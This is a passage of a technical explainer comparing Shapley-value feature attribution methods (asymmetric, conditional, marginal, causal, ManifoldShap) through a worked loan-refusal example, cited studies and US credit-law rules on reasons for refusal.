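Frye and colleagues write that asymmetric Shapley values uniquely satisfy efficiency, linearity (additivity plus proportional scaling) and the dummy axiom. These values are unique only as a family, with one method for each choice of weights, and only under an additional condition. The three axioms alone also permit a rule that gives income twice the joint −0.17 and the missed payment minus one times it. The applicant would then get −0.07 for income and 0.46 for the missed payment, although learning her income raises the expected prediction in both orders. The additional condition, which excludes such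 rules, is that a feature that never lowers v can't get a negative attribution.

Their experiments show how much the order can matter. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, which leaves one in 495 orders. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value, about 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, so when it is revealed before them, it is credited with the information they share. Sex can therefore have a large asymmetric value even if the model makes little direct use of it.

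The opposite order can serve as a test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of university admissions in which men got in more often than women. In the first, the only reason was that women applied more to the competitive department. In the second, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. When department was revealed before gender, gender got a value of zero in the first set and a positive value in the second. (A sign error in the equations in their appendix would make the women's preferred department the easier one, but this doesn't affect the logic of the test.) The test relies on the assumption that department is a fair ground for admission, and someone has to decide that before choosing the order.

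Frye and colleagues also used one-second brain recordings, each divided into 178 time steps, to detect epileptic seizures. With the steps revealed in time order, the asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while the ordinary Shapley values stayed within a factor of 10. The early steps got larger asymmetric values because they came first and the later ones added little. They were not otherwise special, since each recording was an arbitrary snapshot of continuing activity. The running total of the asymmetric values closely matched the accuracy of models trained on the first t steps alone, so the values measure what each step adds to the earlier ones.

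### When putting causes first backfires

Putting causes first gives them more credit only if cause and effect carry overlapping information. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* that the feature revealed last receives the entire interaction. In the loan model the interaction is −0.17, so a feature gets more credit when it is revealed first. When two features together provide more information than the sum of what each provides alone, the interaction is positive and a feature gets more credit when it is revealed later.

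They measure this by how much each feature reduces the variance of the outcome. If the outcome is the product of two independent, normally distributed features with mean zero, knowing the first feature doesn't change the expected outcome, so the second gets all the credit. If the outcome is (2X₁ + 2X₂)², the second feature gets three times as much credit as the first, although the two are interchangeable in the formula. A search for root causes that relied on these values would point to the feature nearest the outcome.

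In data on crime in US communities, the share of residents aged 12 to 29 explains 7.58% of the variance in violent crime, and the share of men who have never married explains 9.22%. Together they explain 22.70%, more than the sum of 16.80%, although one would expect less than the sum because the two are strongly correlated. If age is added first, marital status is credited with the remaining 15.12%, compared with the 9.22% it explains alone.

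Kelen and colleagues propose using asymmetric values with generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature and so have no interactions of this kind. On the crime data, the additive model explains 10.83% with both features, and marital status gets 3.25% when it comes second. This remedy is incomplete because two measurements can share an error that cancels when the model adds them, which makes each nearly useless without the other. Kelen and colleagues found no such case in their data.

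An additive model gives tidier attributions, but the loss of accuracy varies a great deal. With all features included, the additive model leaves 41% of the variance in violent crime unexplained, compared with 38% for an unrestricted model. The loss is much larger for air pollution in five Chinese cities, where the figures are 83% and 63%.

Kelen and colleagues conclude that the method generally works well but isn't always reliable for finding root causes. It also depends on a correct causal order, which Frye and colleagues advise having a domain expert check. The software package *shapr* (2025) lets users specify a partial order, with features of equal standing grouped together. It also offers causal Shapley values, which change the value function itself.

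### Splitting interactions

A different weakness of the ordinary Shapley value is that it divides every interaction equally between the features involved, without showing that they interacted. In the example that Saabas used against his own tree method, the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two features is present. The average is 0.5, so an individual with an outcome of 1 gets 0.25 for each feature. An additive model in which each feature separately raised the prediction by 0.25 would produce the same explanation. A reader couldn't tell which model made the prediction, even though each feature is informative on its own only in the additive model.

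Interaction indices report the joint part separately. In 1999 Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens generalised the Shapley value to groups of players. For a pair of features i and j, their index starts from the amount by which the joint effect exceeds the separate effects when the observer already knows the set S:

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

It then averages this over all sets S of other features, with the weights |S|!(n − |S| − 2)!/(n − 1)!. These are the Shapley weights for a game in which the pair counts as one player. iBreakDown uses only the value for empty S as its interaction term. The loan model has no other features, so both measures give −0.17.

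The SHAP software can display such values for tree models as a table, with half of each pair's interaction in each of two cells. For the refused applicant, it would contain:

| | Income | Missed payment | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.27 | −0.085 | +0.185 |
| Missed payment | −0.085 | +0.29 | +0.205 |

The first two columns add up to 0.39. A table of pairs does not show interactions among three or more features. The n-Shapley values of Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg extend the idea to groups of up to n features, but they make the explanation much longer. A model with 11 features has 55 pairs and 165 groups of three.

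An interaction index also describes the value function, which may differ sharply from the model. The applicant's index is negative (−0.17), even though the model predicts 0.80 for the two problems together and adding their separate effects would give only 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.40. Substitution would make the index positive, as with iBreakDown.

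## What it means not to know a feature: conditional, marginal and causal expectations

The Shapley formula averages the changes in v, but it doesn't determine v. Defining v means choosing what the model predicts for an applicant when we know that her income is unstable but know nothing about her payments. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and for the refused applicant, the choice between them changes which problem counts as the main reason for the refusal.

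### Three ways to average over an unknown feature

The observer in the loan example has so far used the conditional expectation, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], which averages only over people who match the applicant on the known features. The marginal expectation is the substitution from Staniak and Biecek's break-down plots. It keeps the whole population and overwrites only the known features:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{N∖S})].

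The causal expectation uses the do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for reasoning about cause and effect. The expression do(X_S = x_S) means that someone sets the features in S to these values from outside, instead of merely observing them:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Setting a feature changes whatever it causes and leaves its own causes alone, so this value function depends on which features influence which.

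All three expectations give 0.41 for the refused applicant when nothing is known and 0.80 when everything is. They differ when only one fact is known. With only her income known, the conditional expectation is 0.68 and the marginal expectation is 0.50. With only the missed payment known, they are 0.70 and 0.55.

For the causal expectation, suppose that unstable income leads to missed payments, that missed payments have no effect on income, and that nothing else affects both. Setting income to unstable then raises the rate of missed payments to 80%, so v is 0.68. Setting a missed payment doesn't change anyone's income, so v is 0.55. The Shapley values are:

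| Value function | v, income known | v, payment known | Income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.185 | 0.205 |
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Causal (income affects payments) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

Conditional and marginal values both make the missed payment the larger contribution. Causal values give income twice as much as the missed payment.

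Sundararajan and Najmi prove that conditional and marginal values are equal when the features are independent. Using the marginal expectation does not require assuming independence, however, because it overwrites only the known features and keeps the real combinations of the unknown ones. If the loan model also used age, an observer who knew only the applicant's income would average over real pairs of age and payment history. When no features are known, the marginal expectation is therefore the true average, 0.41. Datta, Sen and Zick's method starts from 0.35 instead, because it treats all the features as independent throughout.

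### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

The main objection to conditional values is that they can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose the lender switches to a model that uses only missed payments and predicts a risk of 0.10 without one and 0.70 with one. The base value is 0.40, and the gap for the applicant is 0.30. Learning that her income is unstable raises the conditional expectation to 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.58, because it makes a missed payment more likely. Once the missed payment is known, her income adds nothing. Income therefore gets (0.18 + 0) / 2 = 0.09, and the missed payment gets (0.30 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.21. The marginal expectation stays at 0.40 when only her income is known, so income gets zero and the missed payment gets the full 0.30.

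An applicant who saw the conditional explanation might conclude that reporting a steadier income would have lowered her predicted risk, when in fact it would have stayed at 0.70. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent income from receiving credit here, because learning about her income changes v.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for the size of the effect in a linear model β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. If both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ, the conditional Shapley value of the first is

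φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

The term β₁x₁ is the marginal value. The rest is added to the first feature's attribution and subtracted from the second's. If β₁ = 0, the model doesn't use the first feature, but that feature still gets an attribution of ρβ₂x₁/2.

The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model on 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year, using ten features: age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements. They used Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. Only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement had nonzero coefficients, but the conditional values of the other seven features were also nonzero. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that this could mislead a fairness audit, since a model that had correctly left out a sensitive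 feature could appear to use it.

The sign of a conditional value can also mislead. In another of their examples, the model is 100x + y, so raising y always raises the output. Three combinations of x and y are equally common: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional value of y is about +16 for an individual with x = 1 and y = 0, and about −8 for one with x = 1 and y = 1. The low y gets the positive attribution because it occurs only with x = 1, so learning that y is 0 reveals that x is 1, which adds 100 to the output. Someone who compared the two explanations would think that a higher y lowers the output.

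### Unique values and equal credit

Conditional expectations are also hard to estimate when features are continuous, because few people share exactly the same value. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the extreme case, in which each of an individual's feature values occurs only once in the data. Once the observer knows any one of these values, the individual's own record is the only match, so the expectation becomes f(x). In every order, the first feature revealed gets the whole difference between f(x) and the average prediction, and the others get zero. Averaging over all orders therefore gives every feature the same amount, whatever the model.

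If the loan data recorded income to the cent and the date of a missed payment to the second, each feature would get an attribution of 0.195. With ten such features, each would get 0.039. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data would likewise make each patient's ten attributions equal.

One remedy is to count values within a set tolerance of each other as matches. On the diabetes data, tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations gave different attributions, and no clear way to choose the tolerance emerged.

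This problem comes from estimating the expectation with exact matches in a finite dataset. In a large enough population, people with almost exactly the applicant's income would still have varied payment histories, and the conditional expectation would be well defined. A lender has only its own records, so to estimate the conditional expectation it has to assume something about how the features vary together, which it doesn't have to do for the marginal expectation.

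### The claimed failure of linearity

Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that conditional values violate linearity, meaning the attributions for the sum of two models can differ from the sum of the two models' attributions. In their example, nearly everyone has x = 1 and y = 1 or 2, but one very rare individual has x = 5 and y = 5. One model computes y² and the other x.

They explain y² as a function of y alone, so y gets 25 − 2.5 = 22.5. They explain x as a function of x alone, so y gets 0. In the combined model x + y², either feature is enough to identify the rare individual, so each gets half the gap between the prediction and the average, (30 − 3.5) / 2 = 13.25. The attribution to y in the combined model therefore differs from the sum of its attributions in the two separate models, 22.5 + 0.

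The discrepancy arises only because the set of features changes between the calculations. With both features available, x = 5 also determines the individual's value of y², so x and y get 11.25 each for the model that computes y². For the model that computes x, they get (5 − 1) / 2 = 2 each. Each feature's total is therefore 11.25 + 2 = 13.25, as linearity requires. Sundararajan and Najmi report the 11.25 each in their preceding example, to show that x gets credit even when the model ignores it.

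Conditional values are linear in general, because

E[f₁(X) + f₂(X) | X_S = x_S] = E[f₁(X) | X_S = x_S] + E[f₂(X) | X_S = x_S]

for every set S. The value functions add up, and the Shapley value preserves sums. The large failures that Sundararajan and Najmi report for a pair of small decision trees on the diabetes data must also come from a change in the features or the data. The example therefore adds nothing to the case against conditional values beyond the credit they give to unused features.

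### Intervening on the model's inputs

The loan and diabetes examples make marginal values look more sensible but don't show why they should be right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) offer a reason in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, where they treat attribution as a causal question about what happens to the output when someone sets an input to a particular value. Observing that value doesn't answer the question, because it also changes what we expect the other inputs to be. If illness causes both unstable income and missed payments, then applicants with an unstable income will have more missed payments even if neither affects the other.

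Their argument separates the real features of a person from the numbers that go into the model. The applicant's real income may well affect her payments. But the number entered in the income field has no effect on the number entered in the payments field. Each input depends only on the corresponding real feature, and the output depends only on the inputs. If someone overwrites the income field, the payments field keeps whatever value it had. Applied to the inputs, the causal expectation is therefore the marginal one:

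E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{N∖S})].

The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer, and it explains why marginal values are also called interventional.

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper defined SHAP with the conditional expectation but approximated it with the marginal expectation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation is the right quantity. They wrote partly to stop others from "improving" the software with better estimates of the conditional expectation, and they cite Aas and colleagues as an example. They note that SHAP's developers had already changed its method for tree models in line with this view.

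Sundararajan and Najmi also make a complaint about symmetry, that the rarer of two values can get more credit. Janzing and colleagues find this reasonable, because the attributions explain a deviation from the average, and an unusual value accounts for more of that deviation than a common one.

Their experiments are less persuasive. They take β_j(x_j − E[x_j]) as the correct attribution for a linear model and measure how far each method's values are from it. They simulated data with 3 and with 10 features, and used 10,299 records of smartphone sensor readings, from which they repeatedly picked four features and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. The marginal values came closer to the target. But for a linear model, the target is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so any error in the marginal values can only come from estimation. The experiments therefore show how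 far apart the two kinds of value are, but don't show which is correct.

### Predictions for applicants who don't exist

Overwriting features can create combinations of values that are rare or impossible. In the loan population, only 20% of applicants with an unstable income have a clean payment record, but the marginal expectation gives their prediction a weight of 50%. Rozenfeld, who favours marginal values, gives the impossible example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. A model has no training data on impossible combinations, so its predictions for them can be almost anything.

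To see how much this can matter, suppose that everyone with an unstable income has missed a payment and nobody else has. Half of the applicants are then in the first row of the table, with a predicted risk of 0.10, and half are in the last, with 0.80. The base value is 0.45, and the refused applicant's gap is 0.35. The model's outputs for the two mixed rows no longer concern any real person, but the marginal values still depend on them:

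| Output for unstable income, no missed payment | Output for stable income, missed payment | Marginal values: income, payment | Conditional values: income, payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15, 0.20 | 0.175, 0.175 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.375, −0.025 | 0.175, 0.175 |

The two rows of this table describe models that make the same prediction for every real applicant, so no test on the lender's records could distinguish them. Yet the marginal values attribute the refusal mainly to the missed payment for one model and entirely to income for the other.

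Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) write in *Causal Shapley Values* that Aas and colleagues preferred conditional values because marginal ones can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. Christopher Frye and co-authors made a related argument in a 2020 paper on the "data manifold", the region of possible inputs where real data lie. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, describe the objection that a model can match the truth perfectly on all real data and still have misleading Shapley values because of its behaviour elsewhere.

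Rozenfeld replies that this is a practical problem, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, and that better models or data can at least partly solve it. He considers giving credit to unused features a flaw of principle. A defender of marginal values can also point out that the second model would output 0.90 if someone typed in an unstable income and a clean record. The explanation therefore describes the software accurately, though whether this matters to an applicant depends on what she wants to know.

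### Explaining the model or the data

Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2020 that the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the purpose of the explanation. According to Rozenfeld's summary of their paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, marginal values are suited to explaining the model, and conditional values to exploring relationships in the data.

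Both the marginal and the conditional answer can be useful for the model that uses only missed payments. An applicant who asks whether the lender's model considered her income should get the marginal answer, which is zero. A regulator may want to know whether decisions still follow income even though the lender has removed it from the model. The conditional value of 0.09 shows that missed payments partly stand in for income.

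The distinction doesn't settle every case. When two features always occur together, even someone who wants to explain the model may not care how it treats combinations that never occur. And an applicant who asks what she could have done differently is asking about causes in her own life, such as whether a steadier income would have prevented the missed payment. She can't learn that from either marginal or conditional values.

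### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues designed causal Shapley values for questions of this kind. They accept that v should describe an intervention, but they reject the separation between real features and model inputs. Overwriting a model input captures only the feature's direct effect on the model, so a root cause that works through other features, such as a genetic marker, would get little or no credit. Conditional values include indirect effects, but they treat all correlations alike, whatever produced them.

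They compare several causal structures that could lie behind the same data. For the loan model, the possibilities are:

| Why income and payments are related | v, income known | v, payment known | Income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable income causes missed payments | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Missed payments cause unstable income | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.095 | 0.295 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
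| Each influences the other | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.185 | 0.205 |

If the two features share a hidden common cause, setting one has no effect on the other, so the causal values equal the marginal values. If the features influence each other, setting one changes the other just as observing it would, so the causal values equal the conditional values. The lender's records are the same in all four cases, so the lender can't tell from them which case applies.

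The method can also separate direct from indirect effects. Suppose again that unstable income causes missed payments. When income is revealed first, we set it to unstable but keep missed payments at their usual rate of 50%. This raises the expected prediction from 0.41 to 0.50, which is the direct effect. We then let missed payments rise to 80%, which raises it to 0.68. This second step is the indirect effect. When income is revealed second, the payment is already fixed, so the whole step of 0.25 is direct. Averaging over the two orders gives a direct effect of (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17 and an indirect effect of 0.18 / 2 = 0.09, which add up to 0.26.

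The missed payment gets only a direct effect, of 0.13. This is less than its marginal value of 0.22 because setting income to unstable makes a missed payment more likely, so observing one then adds 0.12 to the expected prediction instead of 0.30.

Under the same assumption, causal values also assign 0.09 to income in the model that uses only missed payments. Janzing and colleagues would call this the same mistake that conditional values make, but Heskes and colleagues consider it a real indirect effect. The effect disappears if a hidden factor causes both problems.

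Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from a time trend, the season and the weather. They compared two days in 2012 with nearly the same temperature, 13 °C on 10 October and 13.27 °C on 3 December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day, relatively low for that time of year, and 6,241 for the December day, relatively high. Marginal values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal values divided the credit between temperature and season, which reflected that 13 °C is cold for October and warm for December. The asymmetric version, which always reveals causes first, gave most of the credit to the season.

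Heskes and colleagues prefer the divided explanation because, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed, people tend to explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. They did not test whether users agree, and they call for studies to find out.

Users put the features into groups, order the groups causally, and state whether the features within each group share a hidden common cause or influence one another. They don't need to supply a complete causal diagram. In the bicycle example, the trend came first, then the season, then the weather. The data cannot confirm these assumptions. If the lender wrongly assumed that missed payments cause unstable income, the applicant's income would get an attribution of 0.095 instead of 0.26.

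Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, criticize causal values for setting a feature without first setting its cause. In the loan model, the step from 0.41 to 0.55 gives everyone a missed payment, including people with a stable income, although the applicant may have missed hers only because her income was unstable. Sun and colleagues also reject asymmetric values, because a cause that always comes first gets no share of the extra effect it has in combination with later features.

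Their alternative, DAG-SHAP, treats the arrows in a causal diagram, rather than the features, as the players. The loan model would have three: from income to payments, from income to the prediction, and from payments to the prediction. They write that no other method meets their four requirements of causality, efficiency, externality and exogeneity. Externality means that a feature shares in the gains from combining with its effects, and exogeneity means that a feature gets credit only for influence that originates with it. These two are closely tailored to their criticisms of earlier methods. DAG-SHAP also needs a causal diagram with an arrow for every direct effect, which is more than Heskes and colleagues require.

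### Restricting the average to realistic inputs

Minorics and Blöbaum, two of the three researchers behind the causal argument for marginal values, later addressed its main weakness. With Taufiq, they proposed ManifoldShap, which intervenes on the features but discards unrealistic results:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

Here Z is the set of inputs that count as realistic. It can contain all inputs whose probability density is above a threshold, or it can be the smallest region that covers a chosen share of the population, such as 99.9%. Marginal averaging restricted to Z overwrites the known features in every record with their values from the input being explained, drops the records that then fall outside Z, and averages the predictions for the rest.

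The attributions depend heavily on the size of Z. Suppose the lender admits only combinations that describe more than 20% of applicants. In the original loan population, this leaves the first and last rows of the table, and the starting value rises from 0.41 to 0.45. In these rows, applicants with an unstable income have always missed a payment, and vice versa, so learning either fact raises v to 0.80, and each feature gets 0.175. If the cutoff is low enough to admit all four rows, the features get their ordinary marginal values of 0.17 and 0.22.

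The restriction can also bring back the problem that marginal values were meant to solve. With the 20% cutoff, income gets 0.15 in the model that uses only missed payments, more than the 0.09 it gets from conditional values. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller Z makes the explanation less sensitive to the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, but also less accurate about each input's effect.

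They measured the trade-off on simulated data with two features, which had a correlation of 0.85. The true model used only the first. They explained 500 predictions and counted how often each method gave the unused feature more credit than the used one. They then altered the model outside a region that covered 99.9% of the data, so that it depended on the second feature there, and counted again:

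| Method | Unused feature ranked first, original model | Second feature ranked first, altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | More than 50% |
| Conditional | More than 30% | More than about 10% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

ManifoldShap was slightly worse than marginal values on the original model and much better on the altered one, even though the alteration affected only about one case in a thousand.

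Taufiq and colleagues also tried to expose a deliberately deceptive model, following a design by Dylan Slack and co-authors. They used records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The model classified realistic cases by race alone and unrealistic ones by two invented features correlated with race. Marginal and conditional values both ranked an invented feature first for more defendants than they ranked race first. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an invented feature first.

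This test was favourable to ManifoldShap because the deceptive model used a classifier to identify realistic cases, and the same classifier defined Z. A real auditor would have to guess where a lender's model changes its behaviour. In both experiments, Taufiq and colleagues measured errors against the marginal values of the unaltered model, which someone who prefers conditional values would not accept as the truth.

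### The dispute since 2024

Rozenfeld, of the US lender Capital One, argues that conditional values are unsound because they confuse correlation with causation. In his reading, each order of revealing the features implies a causal claim. Revealing income first assigns credit as if unstable income caused missed payments, while revealing the missed payment first assigns it as if missed payments caused unstable income. Averaging the two orders treats both claims as true, even if a hidden factor causes the correlation.

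The argument is convincing if an attribution is supposed to measure an effect. But someone who hears about a missed payment can reasonably infer that the applicant's income is probably unstable, without believing that one causes the other. If the conditional value is read as a record of what an observer learns, it implies nothing about causes. Rozenfeld assumes that explanation is always about causes, which defenders of conditional values need not accept.

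Gnasso (2026) argues in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* that conditional and marginal values measure different things and that neither is better for every purpose. His example measures a feature's importance across a whole population by how much the feature reduces uncertainty about the model's predictions. The model, 2x₁ + x₃, ignores x₂, which has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. All features have a variance of 1, so 2x₁ contributes a variance of 4. Knowing x₂ alone removes 64% of this, or 2.56, and knowing it after x₁ removes nothing, so its conditional importance is the average of the two, 1.28. The conditional importance of x₁ is 2.72. With marginal averaging, x₁ gets the full 4 and x₂ gets zero.

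More data would not make the two answers agree. In 60 simulated datasets of 500 records each, Gnasso's conditional method found x₂ significant every time, while the marginal method found it significant in only 5% of them, about the rate expected by chance. Both results were correct for what each method measures. But Gnasso says the conditional result describes how the model uses its features internally, which is hard to reconcile with an importance of 1.28 for a feature the model doesn't use.

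Existing software can compute either marginal or conditional values. According to Gnasso, recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, use marginal averaging by default, *shapr* specialises in conditional values, and a 2026 package called xplainfi offers both for measuring importance across a dataset. A bank that gave the refused applicant a Shapley explanation could therefore report 0.17 or 0.185 for her income, depending on the package and its settings.

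## Choosing the starting point and the output scale

Both of the bank's possible figures for income, 0.17 and 0.185, start from 0.41, the average prediction for all applicants. Even if the bank has settled on marginal values, it could average over a different group. The attributions would then explain why her risk is 0.80 when that group's average is lower. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) call this a contrastive explanation and argue that the person asking for it should choose the comparison. In one of their examples, grading software gives a student's work a B+. A useful explanation would compare it with work that got an A−, the next grade up, instead of with everything the software graded.

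### Comparing the applicant with one person at a time

The smallest possible reference group is a single person. Suppose we compare the refused applicant with someone who has a stable income and no missed payment, and whose predicted risk is 0.10. Switching that person's income to unstable raises the prediction to 0.20, and adding a missed payment raises it to 0.80. In the other order, the prediction goes from 0.10 to 0.30 and then to 0.80. Income's average step is (0.10 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.30, and the missed payment's is (0.60 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.40. The same calculation for each type of applicant gives:

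| Person she is compared with | Their predicted risk | Income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable income, no missed payment | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Unstable income, no missed payment | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Stable income, missed payment | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unstable income, missed payment | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Merrick and Taly prove that the marginal Shapley values for any reference group are the average of these one-person comparisons, weighted by how common each type of person is in the group. Against all applicants, income therefore gets 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.17. Conditional values can't be broken down this way, because each fact the observer learns changes which people remain in the average.

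Other groups give other answers:

| Reference group | Base value | Income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Applicants with a predicted risk under 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.283 | 0.367 |
| Applicants who missed a payment | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |

The second group leaves out only people with the same two problems as the applicant. Comparisons with them add nothing to either attribution, so removing them increases both by the same factor. Everyone in the third group has missed a payment, so the missed payment can't explain why her risk is higher than theirs. Its attribution is therefore zero, although it is the larger one in the other two rows.

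With real data, leaving out the rejected applicants can change the proportions too. Merrick and Taly trained a model on loans from the US company Lending Club and explained a predicted default risk of 0.28 for a borrower with a high income. They assumed that the lender accepts 15% of applications, so it would reject this borrower's application. Compared with all applications, whose average risk was 0.14, the attributions were 0.10 for recently opened accounts, 0.03 for address, and 0.00 for credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio. Compared with the accepted applications, whose average risk was 0.05, the attributions were 0.02 for credit score, 0.02 for income and 0.03 for debt-to-income ratio.

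The first comparison was mostly with other people the lender would have turned down, and it made three of the five features look irrelevant. But recently opened accounts were the main reason in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11.

### What the average hides

Averaging over many references can conceal large effects. Merrick and Taly also explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour. Temperature got an average attribution of +47 and the hour of the day only +3, even though the hour had the largest attribution of all five features in more than 60% of the one-to-one comparisons. The hour's attribution was strongly positive against some references and strongly negative against others, so the effects nearly cancelled out.

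The refused applicant's attributions can't cancel in this way, because she has both problems and each can only raise the predicted risk. But her average of 0.17 for income still hides that the individual comparisons give 0, 0.30 or 0.50.

An average attribution can hide differences between references, so Merrick and Taly grouped references with similar attributions into clusters. They tried this on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, for a highly educated person with a prediction of only about 0.06. Education's average attribution was −0.01, but education raised the prediction by 0.08 against one cluster, with 28% of the references, and lowered it by 0.15 and 0.47 against two smaller clusters, with 10% and 2%. More than half of the references were in a cluster with predictions about as low as this person's, so comparing against them left almost no difference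 to explain. The clusters show variation that the average hides, but the user has to read five lists of numbers instead of one.

Some reference distributions consist mostly of people who are rare in the real data. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method can be read as drawing each feature uniformly from its whole range. Applied to the income model, it attributed −0.79 to the person's lack of capital gains because almost every artificial reference had capital gains, even though more than 90% of the people in the data had none.

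Sampling error shrinks as the sample of references grows, but the spread over references doesn't, because it is a property of the model and the population. With 100 randomly chosen references for the bicycle prediction, the hour of the day had an attribution of −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test data, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. In 2019, SHAP's general-purpose method displayed a warning if a user supplied more than 100 references, so a user who followed it could have reported the wrong sign.

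### A single baseline

A method that uses only one reference input, or baseline, is the limiting case of a reference population. Sundararajan and Najmi call it Baseline Shapley and define it as

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_{N∖S}),

where x′ is the baseline. Its appeal is that the axioms then apply directly to the model. If the model treats two features identically, and the two have equal values both in the individual and in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

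Comparing a prediction with the population average can understate the role of a feature that the model relies on. In a hiring example that Merrick and Taly use, the model recommends only men who are good at lifting. Of the applicants, 90% are men and half are good lifters. Compared with all applicants, a man who lifts well gets 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, because most of the others are also men. Compared with a woman who isn't a good lifter, he gets 0.50 for each. The first comparison shows what distinguishes him from the other applicants, and the second shows the rule that the model follows. Someone checking the model for sex discrimination could easily overlook the 0.05.

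Taufiq and colleagues prefer to start from the average prediction because the choice of a single baseline can be arbitrary. Using the average applicant as the baseline doesn't solve this. In the loan model, that applicant would have half an unstable income and half a missed payment, which no real applicant has. The prediction for the average input also generally differs from the average prediction. The formula 0.10 + 0.10A + 0.20B + 0.40AB reproduces the four predictions in the table, and for A = B = 0.5 it gives 0.35, while the average prediction is 0.41.

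A baseline also hides the effect of any feature on which the person matches it, because that feature gets zero. This can be useful. One proposal is to match the baseline to the person on features she can't change, so that the explanation covers only those she can. For example, the refused applicant can't undo her missed payment. If we compare her with people who have also missed one, as in the third reference group, income gets 0.10 and the missed payment gets zero.

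The 0.10 is still a poor guide to how much she could lower her predicted risk, because 80% of the people in that group also have an unstable income. Compared only with those who have a stable income, she gets 0.50 for income, which is exactly how much her predicted risk would fall if the bank's records showed a stable income and nothing else changed. If the bank matched the baseline on sex or age, however, that feature would get zero even if the model relied on it heavily.

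### Reasons for refusal in US credit law

US credit law lets lenders choose the reference group. In its comment, the CFPB accepts a comparison with either all applicants or those who only just passed. It also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison.

For a scorecard, marginal Shapley values meet this standard because each factor's attribution is the applicant's score on that factor minus the reference group's average. Conditional values can differ from these differences. For example, the additive version of the loan model predicts risks of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The applicant's differences from the average are 0.05 for income and 0.10 for the missed payment, but the conditional values are 0.065 and 0.085.

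A model with interactions has no separate score for each factor, so there is nothing to compare a Shapley explanation with to check that it is "substantially similar". The bank's choice between the two permitted groups can also change the main reason it gives. If the refused applicant is compared with all applicants, her main reason is the missed payment, but if she is compared with those who only just qualify at a lending limit of 0.30, it is her income, which gets the whole 0.50.

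Other parts of the comment limit this freedom. The reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored, so a bank whose model ignores income could not list income just because its conditional value was 0.09. The lender also may not leave out any principal reason for the refusal. A bank that matched its baseline on missed payments, and therefore never reported them, would risk breaking that rule. The CFPB adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

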